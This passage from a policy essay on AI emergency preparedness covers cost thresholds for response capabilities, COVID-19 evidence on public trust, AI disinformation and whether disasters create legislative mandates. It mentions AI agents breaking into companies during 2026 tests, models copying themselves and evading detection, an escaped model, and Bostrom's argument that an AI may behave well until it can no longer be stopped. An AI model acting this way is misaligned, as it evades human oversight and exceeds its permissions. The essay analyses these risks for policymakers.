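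The no-regret rule also largely ignores cost. A measure that requires only money and effort gets the best possible score for externalities, even if it is very expensive. A government could regret paying for a "no-regret" capability that it never used. Labels like "no-regret" and "robust" can also be applied to almost anything. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, begins its list of robust options for AI preparedness with a unified EU capital market, which may be a good idea but would do little in an emergency.

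Officials can often avoid estimating an exact probability by asking how likely a failure would have to be for a measure to pay for itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a response team costs $5 million a year and would reduce the damage from a $10 billion failure by $1 billion. The team is worth its cost if the chance of such a failure is above 0.5% a year. Experts who disagree about whether the chance is 2% or 20% would still agree that the team is worth its cost. The team might also help with ordinary cyberattacks and faulty updates, which would lower the threshold.

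The objection is much stronger for expensive measures that would help only in the worst cases. In the pilot, the capabilities needed only in existential scenarios were all ways to contain computing power, models, deployed systems or infrastructure. If preparing to isolate a country's data centres cost $2 billion a year and would save $100 billion in a crisis, the preparation would be worth the money only if the annual chance of that crisis exceeded 2%. Experts might reasonably disagree about whether the chance is that high, and the answer would depend on how forecasters estimate it.

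A government can spend in stages when it is unsure. It could pay now for coordination, staff and drills, and do the cheap preparatory work for more expensive measures, such as drafting legal orders and mapping data centres. It would pay for the expensive measures themselves only after a warning sign it had defined in advance. One such sign might be evidence from independent evaluators that a model could copy itself to outside computers and avoid detection there.

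Mengesha and colleagues recommend reviewing the scenarios and ratings at agreed warning signs, but they do not specify when a government should start paying for the expensive capabilities. Choosing those signs is hard because the government will pay for equipment it does not need if they are too sensitive, and will have no time to build anything if they appear only days before a crisis. A measure that takes two years to build needs a warning sign that appears at least two years before the danger. If nobody can identify one, the government has to decide now whether to pay for the measure or accept the risk of going without it.

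## How much does public trust matter?

Emergency measures vary in how much public cooperation they need. A cloud company can disconnect a machine whatever people think of the order. But if an AI failure disrupted payments, officials might ask people not to withdraw all their cash. If an agent was stealing passwords, they might ask thousands of companies to replace them overnight. These requests work only if people believe the warning and accept the inconvenience or risk of acting on it.

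Most people cannot check an official warning for themselves. Devine, Valgarðsson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Political trust in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic* that people therefore use trust as a shortcut and are more likely to follow advice from a source they trust. Trust should matter most when the situation is uncertain and following the advice requires sacrifice, as would be the case in many AI emergencies.

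A modest fall in compliance can do a lot of damage. Suppose officials ask 10,000 companies to fix a flaw that a self-spreading AI agent is exploiting. If compliance falls from 90% to 80%, the number of companies still exposed doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, and the agent can use each one it enters to attack others.

Distrust can also make people overreact. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles of the reactor to leave. The advice applied to a few thousand people, but about 144,000 left. The plant's owner had given conflicting information, so many people judged the danger for themselves. In an AI emergency, customers might similarly start a run on a sound bank, or hospitals might disconnect systems that still worked.

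Companies and foreign governments also have to decide whom to trust. A developer that expects officials to use its report against it has a reason to delay submitting it. After the export order of June 2026, a European government that received an American warning about a model might wonder whether the motive was safety or trade. This kind of trust depends on how the parties have treated each other before, and opinion polls measure little of it.

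### The pandemic evidence

The best-known evidence on trust in an emergency comes from covid-19. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), published in *The Lancet*, compared 177 countries and territories between January 2020 and September 2021.

The researchers began with estimates of how many people had caught the virus, including those who were never tested. They adjusted these for factors that governments could not easily change, such as the season, altitude, population density and national income. They also adjusted the share of infected people who died, mainly for age. They then tested whether the remaining differences between countries correlated with preparedness scores, health-care capacity, the quality of government or trust.

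The measure of trust in government combines survey questions about confidence in the national government. The measure of trust between people is the share who agreed that "most people can be trusted". The last column of the table shows the estimated number of infections the world would have avoided if every country had at least matched Denmark's level of trust, which is higher than that of about three-quarters of countries.

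| Type of trust | Share of the variation in infection rates it explained | Estimated reduction in global infections (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| In government | 7.4% | 12.9% (5.7% to 17.8%) |
| Between people | 16.5% | 40.3% (24.3% to 51.4%) |

Neither type of trust was associated with a lower death rate among people already infected. This makes sense if trust works by changing behaviour, since it can make people more willing to stay at home but doesn't improve their treatment in hospital. Among countries rich enough to have plenty of vaccine, those with more trust also had higher vaccination rates.

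The reductions in the table assume that trust caused the lower infection rates, but comparing countries cannot show that it did. Countries where people trust each other also tend to have less corruption and less income inequality. Bollyky and colleagues tested these factors one at a time, so the effect attributed to trust may come from the other factors. The infection figures were also estimates from a model. About 61% of the variation between countries remained unexplained after the researchers accounted for trust.

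### Why preparedness scores predicted so little

The 2019 Global Health Security Index scored countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States ranked first, then had one of the worst COVID-19 outbreaks among rich countries. Bollyky and colleagues found no meaningful link between these scores and infection or death rates. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic scored poorly but had low adjusted infection and death rates.

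One explanation is that the scores measured whether a country had laboratories, plans and trained staff, but not whether its leaders would use them well. Bollyky and colleagues blame poor leadership and dysfunctional politics. They add that the index's designers meant it to reveal gaps that needed funding, not to predict the outcome of a particular pandemic.

Another explanation is that the comparison was unfair. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found that better-prepared countries recorded more of their cases, which made them look worse. Rich countries also have older populations, and older people were more likely to die of COVID-19.

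Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both problems in 183 countries. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. Before they adjusted for age, better-prepared countries had slightly more deaths, with a correlation of 0.11 (on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship). After the adjustment, better-prepared countries had fewer deaths, with a correlation of −0.39. Public confidence in government had almost the same correlation with deaths, at −0.37.

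This result seriously challenges the idea that trust mattered and preparation did not. But several of the researchers had helped produce the index, and the result disappeared when they used excess-death estimates from the World Health Organization and *The Economist*.

The detailed results are more useful for planners than the overall score. Government effectiveness, one component of the index, had a correlation of −0.60 with deaths. The correlation was −0.27 for emergency planning and −0.12 for exercising the plans, the last of which could easily be due to chance. The index's predictive power therefore seems to come partly from the general quality of government, which an emergency plan can't provide.

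*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar view using data from 59 countries. Countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link was weaker among rich countries alone and among emerging economies alone. The scores may therefore mostly have measured wealth. But splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a real effect harder to detect, and the sample left out most poor countries because they lacked complete death records.

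AI preparedness scores could fail in the same way. A country could score well on incident response in Qiao and colleagues' 24-country study and still respond badly if its leaders ignored expert advice or the public didn't follow the government's instructions.

### Does trust make people comply?

Studies of individuals find a weaker link than the comparison of countries might suggest. Devine and colleagues combined 67 studies with almost 1.5 million observations. Trust in political institutions had a correlation of 0.11 with following the rules and 0.10 with vaccination, so it explains only about 1% of the differences between people in each behaviour. The link with rejecting conspiracy theories was stronger, at 0.23. *Political trust and health compliance during a health crisis* (2026) reviewed 151 studies and found that 63 (42%) reported no significant link, a mixed result or a negative one.

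Many of these studies asked people to describe their own behaviour, which is unreliable. *Trust and Compliance to Public Health Policies in Times of Covid-19* (Bargain and Aminjonov, 2020) used data on people's movements instead. When European governments announced lockdowns, people in high-trust regions cut non-essential trips more than people in low-trust regions did. *A Matter of Trust* compared countries and found that public information campaigns reduced cases and deaths only where trust in government was high.

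Public trust probably matters more in AI failures that spread from one organization to another than in those that don't. In an epidemic, even a small effect of trust on each person can have a large effect on a country, because each person who avoids infection also protects the people they would have infected. The same would apply to an AI agent that spreads between companies' networks, but not to a faulty model in hospitals, where each hospital that follows the advice mainly protects its own patients.

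The 40% figure is for trust between people, where the evidence is less consistent. *The trouble with trust* (2020) examined 84 countries during the 30 days after each one's tenth death. It found more deaths in countries where people trusted each other more, perhaps because they kept meeting, and fewer in countries where people had more confidence in state institutions. The smaller estimate for trust in government is the better guide to whether people would follow an official warning about AI.

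Whom people trust also matters. Devine and colleagues found that trust in health authorities correlated with vaccination at 0.18, compared with 0.07 for trust in the government. Trust in the government mattered more for following the rules. In the United States, people who trusted President Trump were less likely to comply or get vaccinated, so trust in a leader helps only if the leader gives good advice.

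### Whom would people believe about AI?

Most Americans have little confidence in the government or companies on AI. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, before the agent incidents became public. According to The Next Web (2026), 67% had little or no confidence in the government "to regulate use of AI effectively", and 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly.

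Americans' confidence in the government to regulate AI depends heavily on who is in power. In 2024, under President Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that by 2026, under President Trump, Democrats had become the more sceptical party. Many people were probably judging the president more than the agencies that would handle an emergency. Whichever party governs, a large part of the public may doubt the government's warnings from the start.

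Trust in companies is also low. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20%. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), only 12% said businesses were doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), AI companies had a net score of −14 for using AI responsibly, meaning the share of people who trusted them to do so was 14 points smaller than the share who did not. Large technology companies and the federal government scored lower.

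Some institutions would be more believable messengers. In June 2026 Gallup (2026) asked Americans how much confidence they had in a range of institutions.

| Institution | "A great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence |
|---|---|
| The military | 61% |
| The police | 45% |
| Banks | 28% |
| The medical system | 28% |
| The presidency | 27% |
| Large technology companies | 20% |
| Television news | 14% |
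| Congress | 9% |

A general or a police chief may therefore be a better choice than a politician or an AI executive to tell people what to do, though not to explain what went wrong with a model. The White House's Super Intelligence Force would probably speak for the government, but it is too new to have a reputation of its own.

Trust in AI varies widely between countries. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. More than half were unwilling to trust AI. In advanced economies 39% were willing to trust it, compared with 57% in emerging ones. A late-2025 poll of five countries by Edelman, a communications firm, found that 87% of people in China and 32% in the United States trusted AI.

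These international surveys measured trust in AI, not trust in officials during an emergency. People who trust AI might be slower to obey an instruction to stop using it. Low scores also don't prove that a warning would fail. The Loop's *Coronavirus restrictions* points out that most people in Britain followed the first lockdown although trust in government was fairly low, partly because they were afraid of the disease. Fear of an AI failure might be weaker, since people cannot see a rogue agent and may not know anyone it has harmed.

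### Fake warnings and disputed causes

False claims now compete with official ones after almost any disaster, and AI makes them easier to produce. In February 2026 the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, published a study of the problem. Its researchers reviewed earlier work, interviewed 25 experts and simulated a security incident, according to *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (Horton, 2026). They identified at least 15 major crises since July 2024 in which AI helped spread false information. The methods included deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), networks of automated accounts, and false material planted in the sources that AI models learn from.

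Money, as well as politics, can motivate people to spread speculation after a disaster. After a driver rammed a car into the crowd at Liverpool FC's victory parade in 2025, many posts speculated that the suspect was an immigrant or asylum seeker. The security magazine Intersec (2026) reports that 40% of this speculation came from inauthentic accounts, apparently to earn money from the attention.

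The CETaS cases show that AI-made falsehoods are now common after a crisis, but not how much those falsehoods change what people do. Rumours caused violence long before AI. After a teenager murdered three girls in Southport in July 2024, a false claim that he was an asylum seeker spread within hours, and riots began the next day. A parliamentary committee later concluded that the lack of official information had allowed misinformation to spread. Faster and fuller official statements might have helped more than better detection of fakes.

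An AI failure would make official communication harder because people would have good reason to doubt any message. In June 2025 an impostor used an AI-generated voice to pose as US Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contacted three foreign ministers. During an emergency, someone could use a similar fake to tell a hospital to disconnect the wrong system, or to tell another government that the danger had passed.

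People may also dismiss a real message as fake. The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news* describes how the chatbot Grok called a genuine police video fake, in a case that drew about two million views. CETaS wants chatbots to display prominent warnings when users ask about unfolding events. In an AI failure, the chatbot people turn to might be running on the model that failed.

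Governments can prepare for this by announcing in advance where genuine warnings will appear, and by repeating each one on television, radio and official websites so people can compare them. They also need a fast way to correct mistakes. In January 2018 an official in Hawaii sent a false missile alert to phones across the state, and the state took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones.

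CETaS also recommends that the British government set severity thresholds for responding to false information, and agree with AI companies on how to share data quickly. These steps would also help in an AI failure, as long as the company responsible was not the only one supplying data.

The cause of an AI failure may stay uncertain for weeks, as it did after the break-ins by Anthropic's models. Officials could not wait that long to speak, but they could give advice without first explaining the cause. For example, they could tell hospitals to stop using a model for prescriptions, say that they did not yet know why it was making errors, and promise an update at six o'clock. The advice would still be sound even if the first theory about the cause turned out to be wrong.

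Many of the people best able to explain the failure would work for the company that caused it. At Three Mile Island, President Carter dealt with a similar problem by sending Harold Denton, a senior official from the nuclear regulator, who became the main source of information about the reactor. In Britain, the UK AI Security Institute could provide someone like Denton. Choosing someone in the United States would be harder, because people might doubt CAISI's independence from the White House and METR's independence from the companies. Whoever took the job would need direct access to the logs, because a spokesperson who only repeated the company's account would add little.

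### When distrust is useful

Trust is harmful when an institution has not earned it. Toshkov, Carroll and Yesilkagit (2021), in *Government capacity, societal trust or party preferences*, studied how quickly European governments closed schools and imposed lockdowns in early 2020. Countries with less effective governments and lower levels of trust acted faster. The researchers suggest that some governments may have waited too long because they were overconfident in their own abilities. A government with a well-funded AI institute could make the same mistake.

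Distrust can also make individuals more careful. *Ask not what your country can do for you* (2023) found that Europeans hurt by the Great Recession reduced their movements more than others at the start of lockdown. The researchers think these people did not expect the state to protect them, so they protected themselves. Caution works when the right precaution is obvious, such as staying at home. It would work less well against an AI failure, because a cautious person might not know which services to avoid.

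In 2026, distrust of AI companies helped reveal what their agents had done. If the Nightingale Collective and Reuters had assumed the companies were disclosing everything, the public might never have heard of the German wiki.

But this kind of scrutiny took weeks, and a warning about a spreading attack might be useful for only a few hours. Distrust is most useful before and after an emergency, when outsiders have time to check what companies and officials say. During the emergency, people who insist on checking first may act too late. Governments can reduce this conflict by letting outsiders examine their evidence beforehand, so that people have some reason to believe them when there is no time to check.

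Trust also depends on how well institutions perform, so trust and good outcomes may be linked partly because good outcomes increase trust. A government that controls an outbreak becomes more popular. Officials' conduct can also affect trust. In May 2020 newspapers revealed that the British prime minister's chief adviser had travelled across England during lockdown. Researchers at University College London found that confidence in the government then fell sharply in England, but not in Scotland or Wales, which had their own governments and health rules.

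Governments can still build trust during a crisis. Bollyky and colleagues describe how Liberia trained youth leaders, pastors and imams to visit households and find people with Ebola. In Sierra Leone, local teams working with the World Health Organization increased acceptance of vaccine trials. An AI emergency would usually move too fast for household visits. But officials could recruit trusted intermediaries beforehand, such as hospital associations, banks and local technology firms, and agree with them on how to confirm that a warning is real.

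A government would probably also gain some trust simply because a crisis had begun, which political scientists call a rally effect. *Political trust during the Covid-19 pandemic* (2021) used a Dutch household survey from March 2020 and attributed a rise in political trust to the growing number of cases, not to the lockdown. The effect would be weaker if the public blamed the government for the failure, for instance if officials had funded the developer or declared the model safe. It could disappear quickly if the government's first statements turned out to be false.

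## Would a disaster give governments a mandate to act?

In an emergency, officials must work with the powers and staff they already have. New powers, bigger budgets and new agencies require a political mandate, meaning enough support from voters and legislators to pass a law over the objections of those it would restrict. Curi reported in October 2026 that AI executives saw no chance of Congress passing regulation then, but wanted to shape the policies it would turn to after a first catastrophe. They assumed a disaster would change what is politically possible. Political scientists have studied this idea for decades.

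### Three theories of policy change

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) draws on 247 interviews with people involved in American health and transport policy in the late 1970s. Kingdon described three "streams" that run mostly independently: problems competing for attention, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, such as elections and the public mood. A "policy window" opens when a new problem or a political change makes action possible. The law changes if someone attaches a finished proposal to the problem before the window closes, and it often closes quickly.

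If Kingdon is right, Congress would respond to an AI disaster by choosing from the bills already in circulation. It would favour one that suited the political mood, even if its sponsors had written it for a different problem. If no bill was ready, Congress would probably miss the opportunity to act.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He called them focusing events, which he defined as sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, affect a particular place or group, and come to the attention of officials and the public at about the same time. Disasters usually drew attention in Congress, but new laws were more likely where an organised group was ready to demand them. Scientists and engineers pressed for better preparation after large earthquakes, but hurricane preparation had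 no comparable lobby.

Visible damage also helped oil-spill legislation pass. Congress had argued over it for about 15 years when the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in March 1989, and Congress passed a law in August 1990. On Birkland's account, an AI disaster would almost certainly get Congress's attention, but whether it passed a law would depend on how visible the harm was and who had organised beforehand.

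In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explain why policy can stay the same for decades and then change suddenly. A small group of officials, legislators and companies often controls an issue and promotes a favourable image of it. Critics break this "policy monopoly" by changing the image and taking the issue elsewhere, such as to the courts, the states or a different congressional committee. Attention then attracts more attention, and policy can change greatly in a short time.

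This theory predicts a large change after an AI disaster, perhaps larger than the disaster justifies. It also allows for a sudden change without a disaster. Baumgartner and Jones give the example of nuclear power, where American orders for new reactors had collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island.

### Five disasters and the laws that followed

| Disaster | What changed | How fast | What was ready beforehand |
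|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide (1961–62) | American drug makers had to prove that a drug worked before selling it | 12 weeks from the main newspaper story to the President's signature | A Senate bill from April 1961 |
| Three Mile Island (1979) | Better operator training, new emergency plans and an industry safety body | About 9 months for the industry body, 17 for federal rules on emergency plans | Research on the danger, but no major bill |
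| Financial crisis (2008) | A $700 billion bank rescue, then the Dodd-Frank Act | 18 days from the collapse of Lehman Brothers to the rescue law, 22 months to Dodd-Frank | A Treasury reform plan and a proposal for a consumer finance agency |
| Boeing 737 MAX (2018–19) | Grounding of the aircraft, then stricter rules for approving new designs | 3 days after the second crash for the American grounding, 21 months for the law | A software fix in progress, but no major bill |
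| Equifax data breach (2017) | Free credit freezes for consumers | 8 months | Data-security bills dating from 2005 |

Thalidomide, a sedative that many doctors abroad prescribed for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for better evidence of its safety. Senator Estes Kefauver, whose main concern was high prices, already had a drug bill, but a committee had gutted it in June 1962. The *Washington Post* published Kelsey's story on 15 July. Both chambers of Congress then passed a stronger bill with no votes against.

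The new law did not closely match the disaster. Its most important requirement was proof that drugs work, whereas the problem with thalidomide was safety. Kefauver's plan to lower prices by weakening drug patents did not survive. This is close to what Kingdon's theory predicts, since Congress adapted an existing bill.

At Three Mile Island, part of a reactor core melted, but nobody died and later studies found no clear effect on public health. Opponents of nuclear power cited the accident as proof that it was dangerous, while supporters pointed out that the containment building had held. A presidential commission recommended replacing the five-member Nuclear Regulatory Commission with an agency under a single head, but Congress kept the five-member body. Most of the improvements came from the regulator and from nuclear companies, which feared that another accident would ruin them all.

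The financial crisis produced much larger changes, though banks fought them. Three years after Dodd-Frank passed, regulators had finished only about 40% of the nearly 400 rules it required, according to the law firm Davis Polk. In 2018 Congress exempted many medium-sized banks from the strictest requirements. Silicon Valley Bank, which benefited from the change, failed in March 2023.

The 737 MAX crashed twice before the FAA, the US aviation regulator, grounded it. After the first crash killed 189 people in October 2018, the FAA warned pilots about a fault but let the aircraft keep flying. That December, it estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. A second crash killed 157 people in March 2019, and was so similar to the first that it was very hard to blame the pilots or the airlines alone. Weeks before the first crash,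 Congress had made it easier for manufacturers to certify their own designs.

Equifax, a company that keeps credit records, lost the personal data of about 147 million Americans because it had not fixed a known software flaw. The cause was clear, and the chief executive resigned. But few victims could trace any loss to the breach, and Congress has never passed a general data-security law. It did make credit freezes free, in a 2018 act that also loosened the rules for medium-sized banks.

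Four conditions seem to have helped reform: visible victims, a clear cause, a proposal already drafted, and weak opposition. Thalidomide met all four, and Congress passed the resulting law faster than any other in the table except the emergency bank rescue. No bill was ready before the 737 MAX crashes, but 346 deaths and an obvious fault were enough to produce one within two years. The financial crisis did such widespread damage that Congress overcame strong opposition, though the banks later won back some of what they had lost.

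These conditions fit the five cases partly because they were drawn from those cases, so another case is a fairer test. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The victims were visible, the cause was clear and senators soon had a bill to extend background checks on gun buyers. Polls put public support for the checks at around 90%. The bill got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the number it needed to proceed. Strong opposition can therefore block a federal law even when the other three conditions hold. New York, however, passed its own gun law within five weeks of the shooting.

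### Would an AI disaster meet the same conditions?

The table applies the first three conditions to four possible AI failures.

| Failure | Would the victims be visible? | Would the cause be clear? | Is a suitable federal bill ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into companies during a test | Mostly not | Yes, once the developer has checked its logs | Partly: the AI Kill Switch Act exempts structured testing |
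| A faulty model disrupts hospitals | Yes | Perhaps not, since the developer, the software supplier and the hospital could blame one another | Yes, for withdrawing the model |
| Criminals shut down banks with an open-weight model | Yes | Many people would blame only the criminals | Mostly not: the main bills regulate developers |
| An escaped model cuts off a city's power | Yes | Not at first | Partly: an order to the developer would not reach every copy |

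Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of bills in Congress that would regulate the AI industry or help it grow. But few are as complete as Kefauver's drug bill was in 1962. In November the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published an outline of a bill that would require safety frameworks and incident reports and impose civil penalties. They were still asking experts to comment on the legal text, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs.

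AI companies are also preparing. The executives in Curi's report expected Democrats to try to shut AI down quickly after a catastrophe. They thought lawmakers would struggle because they have a limited understanding of AI, the economy depends on AI investment, and open-weight models can't be withdrawn once released. A company that has briefed members of Congress on these problems would have more influence over a bill written in a hurry. That influence could make the bill more practical, or help the company avoid blame.

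The industry's opposition to regulation weakened during 2026. Leading the Future, an industry-funded political group, had raised more than $125 million by February (Axios, *AI insiders are sounding the alarm*, 2026). It lost the only competitive race it entered in November (Hashim, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026). Some industry leaders now want outside restraint. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that racing ahead whatever the consequences seems "absurd" once people understand the stakes (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). The same companies might still fight a law that made them pay for every failure.

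### Polls and the 2026 elections

Most Americans already want more regulation of AI. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that 66% wanted more and 12% wanted less. Support for more regulation was 74% among Democrats and 61% among Republicans. A Harvard CAPS/Harris poll found that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026).

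An AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults in late September found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

People can tell a survey that they support regulation without caring much about it, so it is more useful to know how high a priority they give AI. In December 2025, 7% of Americans put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. Navigator Research found that this share rose to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in early October. By then, AI was level with crime and taxes, but 61% chose inflation and the cost of living.

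The sharpest rise followed the summer's agent incidents and a public warning from Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in early September after four months there and accused frontier developers of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that his warning drew 142 million views on X. Even Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican and a leading advocate of beating China in AI, said guardrails were needed. The election campaign and anger about data centres may also have raised the figures, but the change supports Baumgartner and Jones's view that attention can build without a disaster.

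On 3 November Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate. Franzen (2026) reported in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts had changed hands. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside some local contests, so the result is weak evidence that voters demanded a particular AI law, but it puts more supporters of regulation in Congress. Hashim expects a strong bill to pass in early 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval for the most powerful models.

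Congress may not move this quickly. *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) points out that President Trump can veto any bill. Hashim's early count gave Democrats up to 56 senators and 261 representatives. With those numbers, Democrats would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, but 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto. A disaster could persuade enough Republicans to vote with them, or persuade the President to sign.

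Londono argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that the veto should push Congress towards a light-touch law. Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer is more worried that Congress will pass nothing. According to a summary of Newton's argument in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), the precedent is social media, which Congress debated for years after the 2016 election without passing meaningful regulation, leaving judges and juries to do most of the regulating.

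### Federal rules and state rules

Supporters of a federal law disagree about whether it should replace state laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois already have on safety frameworks and incident reporting. Companies would find a single national standard simpler. A bipartisan draft from June would have blocked state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

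The draft's sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, later introduced the FRONTIER Act. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, describes it as essentially a federal version of the Californian and New York laws. The SAFE AI Act would instead set what Jacobs calls "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could pass stricter laws. The midterms made this approach more likely. *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the results had upended Republican plans to override state laws.

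Whether federal law bars states from regulating AI would affect how quickly lawmakers could respond to a disaster. New York tightened its gun laws after the Sandy Hook shooting when Congress did not. Under such a ban, California could not fill a gap in AI regulation that a disaster had revealed. But a state law would do little about a developer or data centre abroad, where only the federal government has much influence.

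### The administration's case for cooperation

The Trump administration argues that too much caution also causes harm, because rules that slow AI down delay its benefits. Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that "excessive regulation" could cripple a rapidly growing industry (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*). He also suggested that large companies may ask for safety rules to protect themselves from smaller competitors.

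A year later Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that Vance had tried to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). Kratsios called the future "something to be built, not awaited", and presented AI as a chance to improve people's lives. President Trump also says that slowing down would give China an advantage.

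The administration kept to this position after the summer's incidents. In September it announced its accord with leading developers, and Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Officials can agree on an accord in weeks and revise it as the technology changes, whereas Congress took 22 months to pass Dodd-Frank.

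The administration is right that badly designed rules could be costly, and that a rival's models would still be dangerous if only American companies slowed down. But Ortutay and Sanders report that slightly fewer than half of Americans consider competing with China highly important, far below the share who say the same about human control of AI. They also found that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

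A disaster involving a company that had signed the accord would severely damage the case for voluntary cooperation. A disaster involving a Chinese model might strengthen that case, since officials could argue that American companies needed to build better defences quickly. The accord could also reduce pressure for a law after a smaller incident. Kingdon observed that windows for policy change often close because people believe they have already dealt with the problem.

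The task force could help prepare a proposal before any disaster. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's responsibilities, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The report should therefore appear around the start of February 2027, about a month after the new Congress meets. If it recommended making the accord binding, Republicans would have a bill they could support after a disaster without breaking with the President.

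### The hope for a "warning shot"

Some people who worry about catastrophic AI hope for a "warning shot", a smaller failure that comes first and frightens governments into strong regulation. In a 2020 discussion on the forum LessWrong, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo defined a warning shot roughly as an event that makes many of the people who matter much more concerned about AI safety. Since warning shots raise concern by definition, the harder question is how many AI failures would qualify as one.

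The events of 2026 give some support to the hope that a disaster would lead governments to act. The Hugging Face breach did little damage, yet within about three months an administration opposed to regulation had issued an executive order, reached an accord and created a task force. It would presumably do more after a failure that killed people. Others think the evidence was already sufficient. An expert quoted by Common Dreams in July asked what more proof anyone needed, "absent a significant real-world incident".

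After a disaster, people may not agree that AI caused the harm. Curi describes a recent campaign against South Korean financial companies, in which a hacker allegedly used AI tools built on Chinese models to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers. One person could see this as an AI disaster, another as ordinary crime and a third as a reason to distrust China. Each view leads to a different law. The disagreement would be less damaging if an independent body could publish an early account of the cause, as aviation crash investigators do.

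Public attention to a disaster also fades. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", in which the public discovers a problem with alarm, learns what solving it would cost and gradually loses interest. The 737 MAX law set a deadline for new aircraft to have modern cockpit warning systems, but in December 2022, two years after passing the law, Congress waived the deadline for two more versions of the MAX. An AI law could be weakened in the same way if regulators needed years to write the detailed rules, especially since developers might replace their models several times in the meantime.

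The first disaster large enough to change the law might also be too large to recover from. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a capable AI with harmful goals could behave well while it was weak and act on those goals only once people could no longer stop it. In that case, smaller failures might not happen first, or might look like minor faults that engineers had fixed. Systems that fail clumsily, as the agents of 2026 did, are more likely to provide a warning. Fixing their failures could make people more confident without removing the greater danger.

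Finally, Congress might act quickly but choose the wrong target. Public anger about AI already falls mainly on data centres, partly because people can see them and worry about their electricity bills. Developers cancelled a record number of planned centres in the first quarter of 2026 amid local resistance, according to Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026). In November voters approved bans or restrictions in at least 38 jurisdictions, Newsroom America reports. These measures may address local complaints, and they could slow the training of new models if they caused a shortage of computing power, though Newton notes that developers could build elsewhere. They would do nothing about a model that had already escaped.

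The Patriot Act shows how an emergency law can be used well beyond its original purpose. It became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and included several powers that officials had wanted for years. The government later used one section to collect the telephone records of millions of Americans, which a court ruled in 2015 that the section did not allow. An AI law passed in similar haste might give officials broad access to private computers but leave developers' test environments as weak as before. Congress set expiry dates for parts of the Patriot Act, so it later had to debate whether to keep them. An emergency AI law could likewise expire after two years, by which time investigators would probably know what had gone wrong.

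## How do forecasters justify their probabilities?

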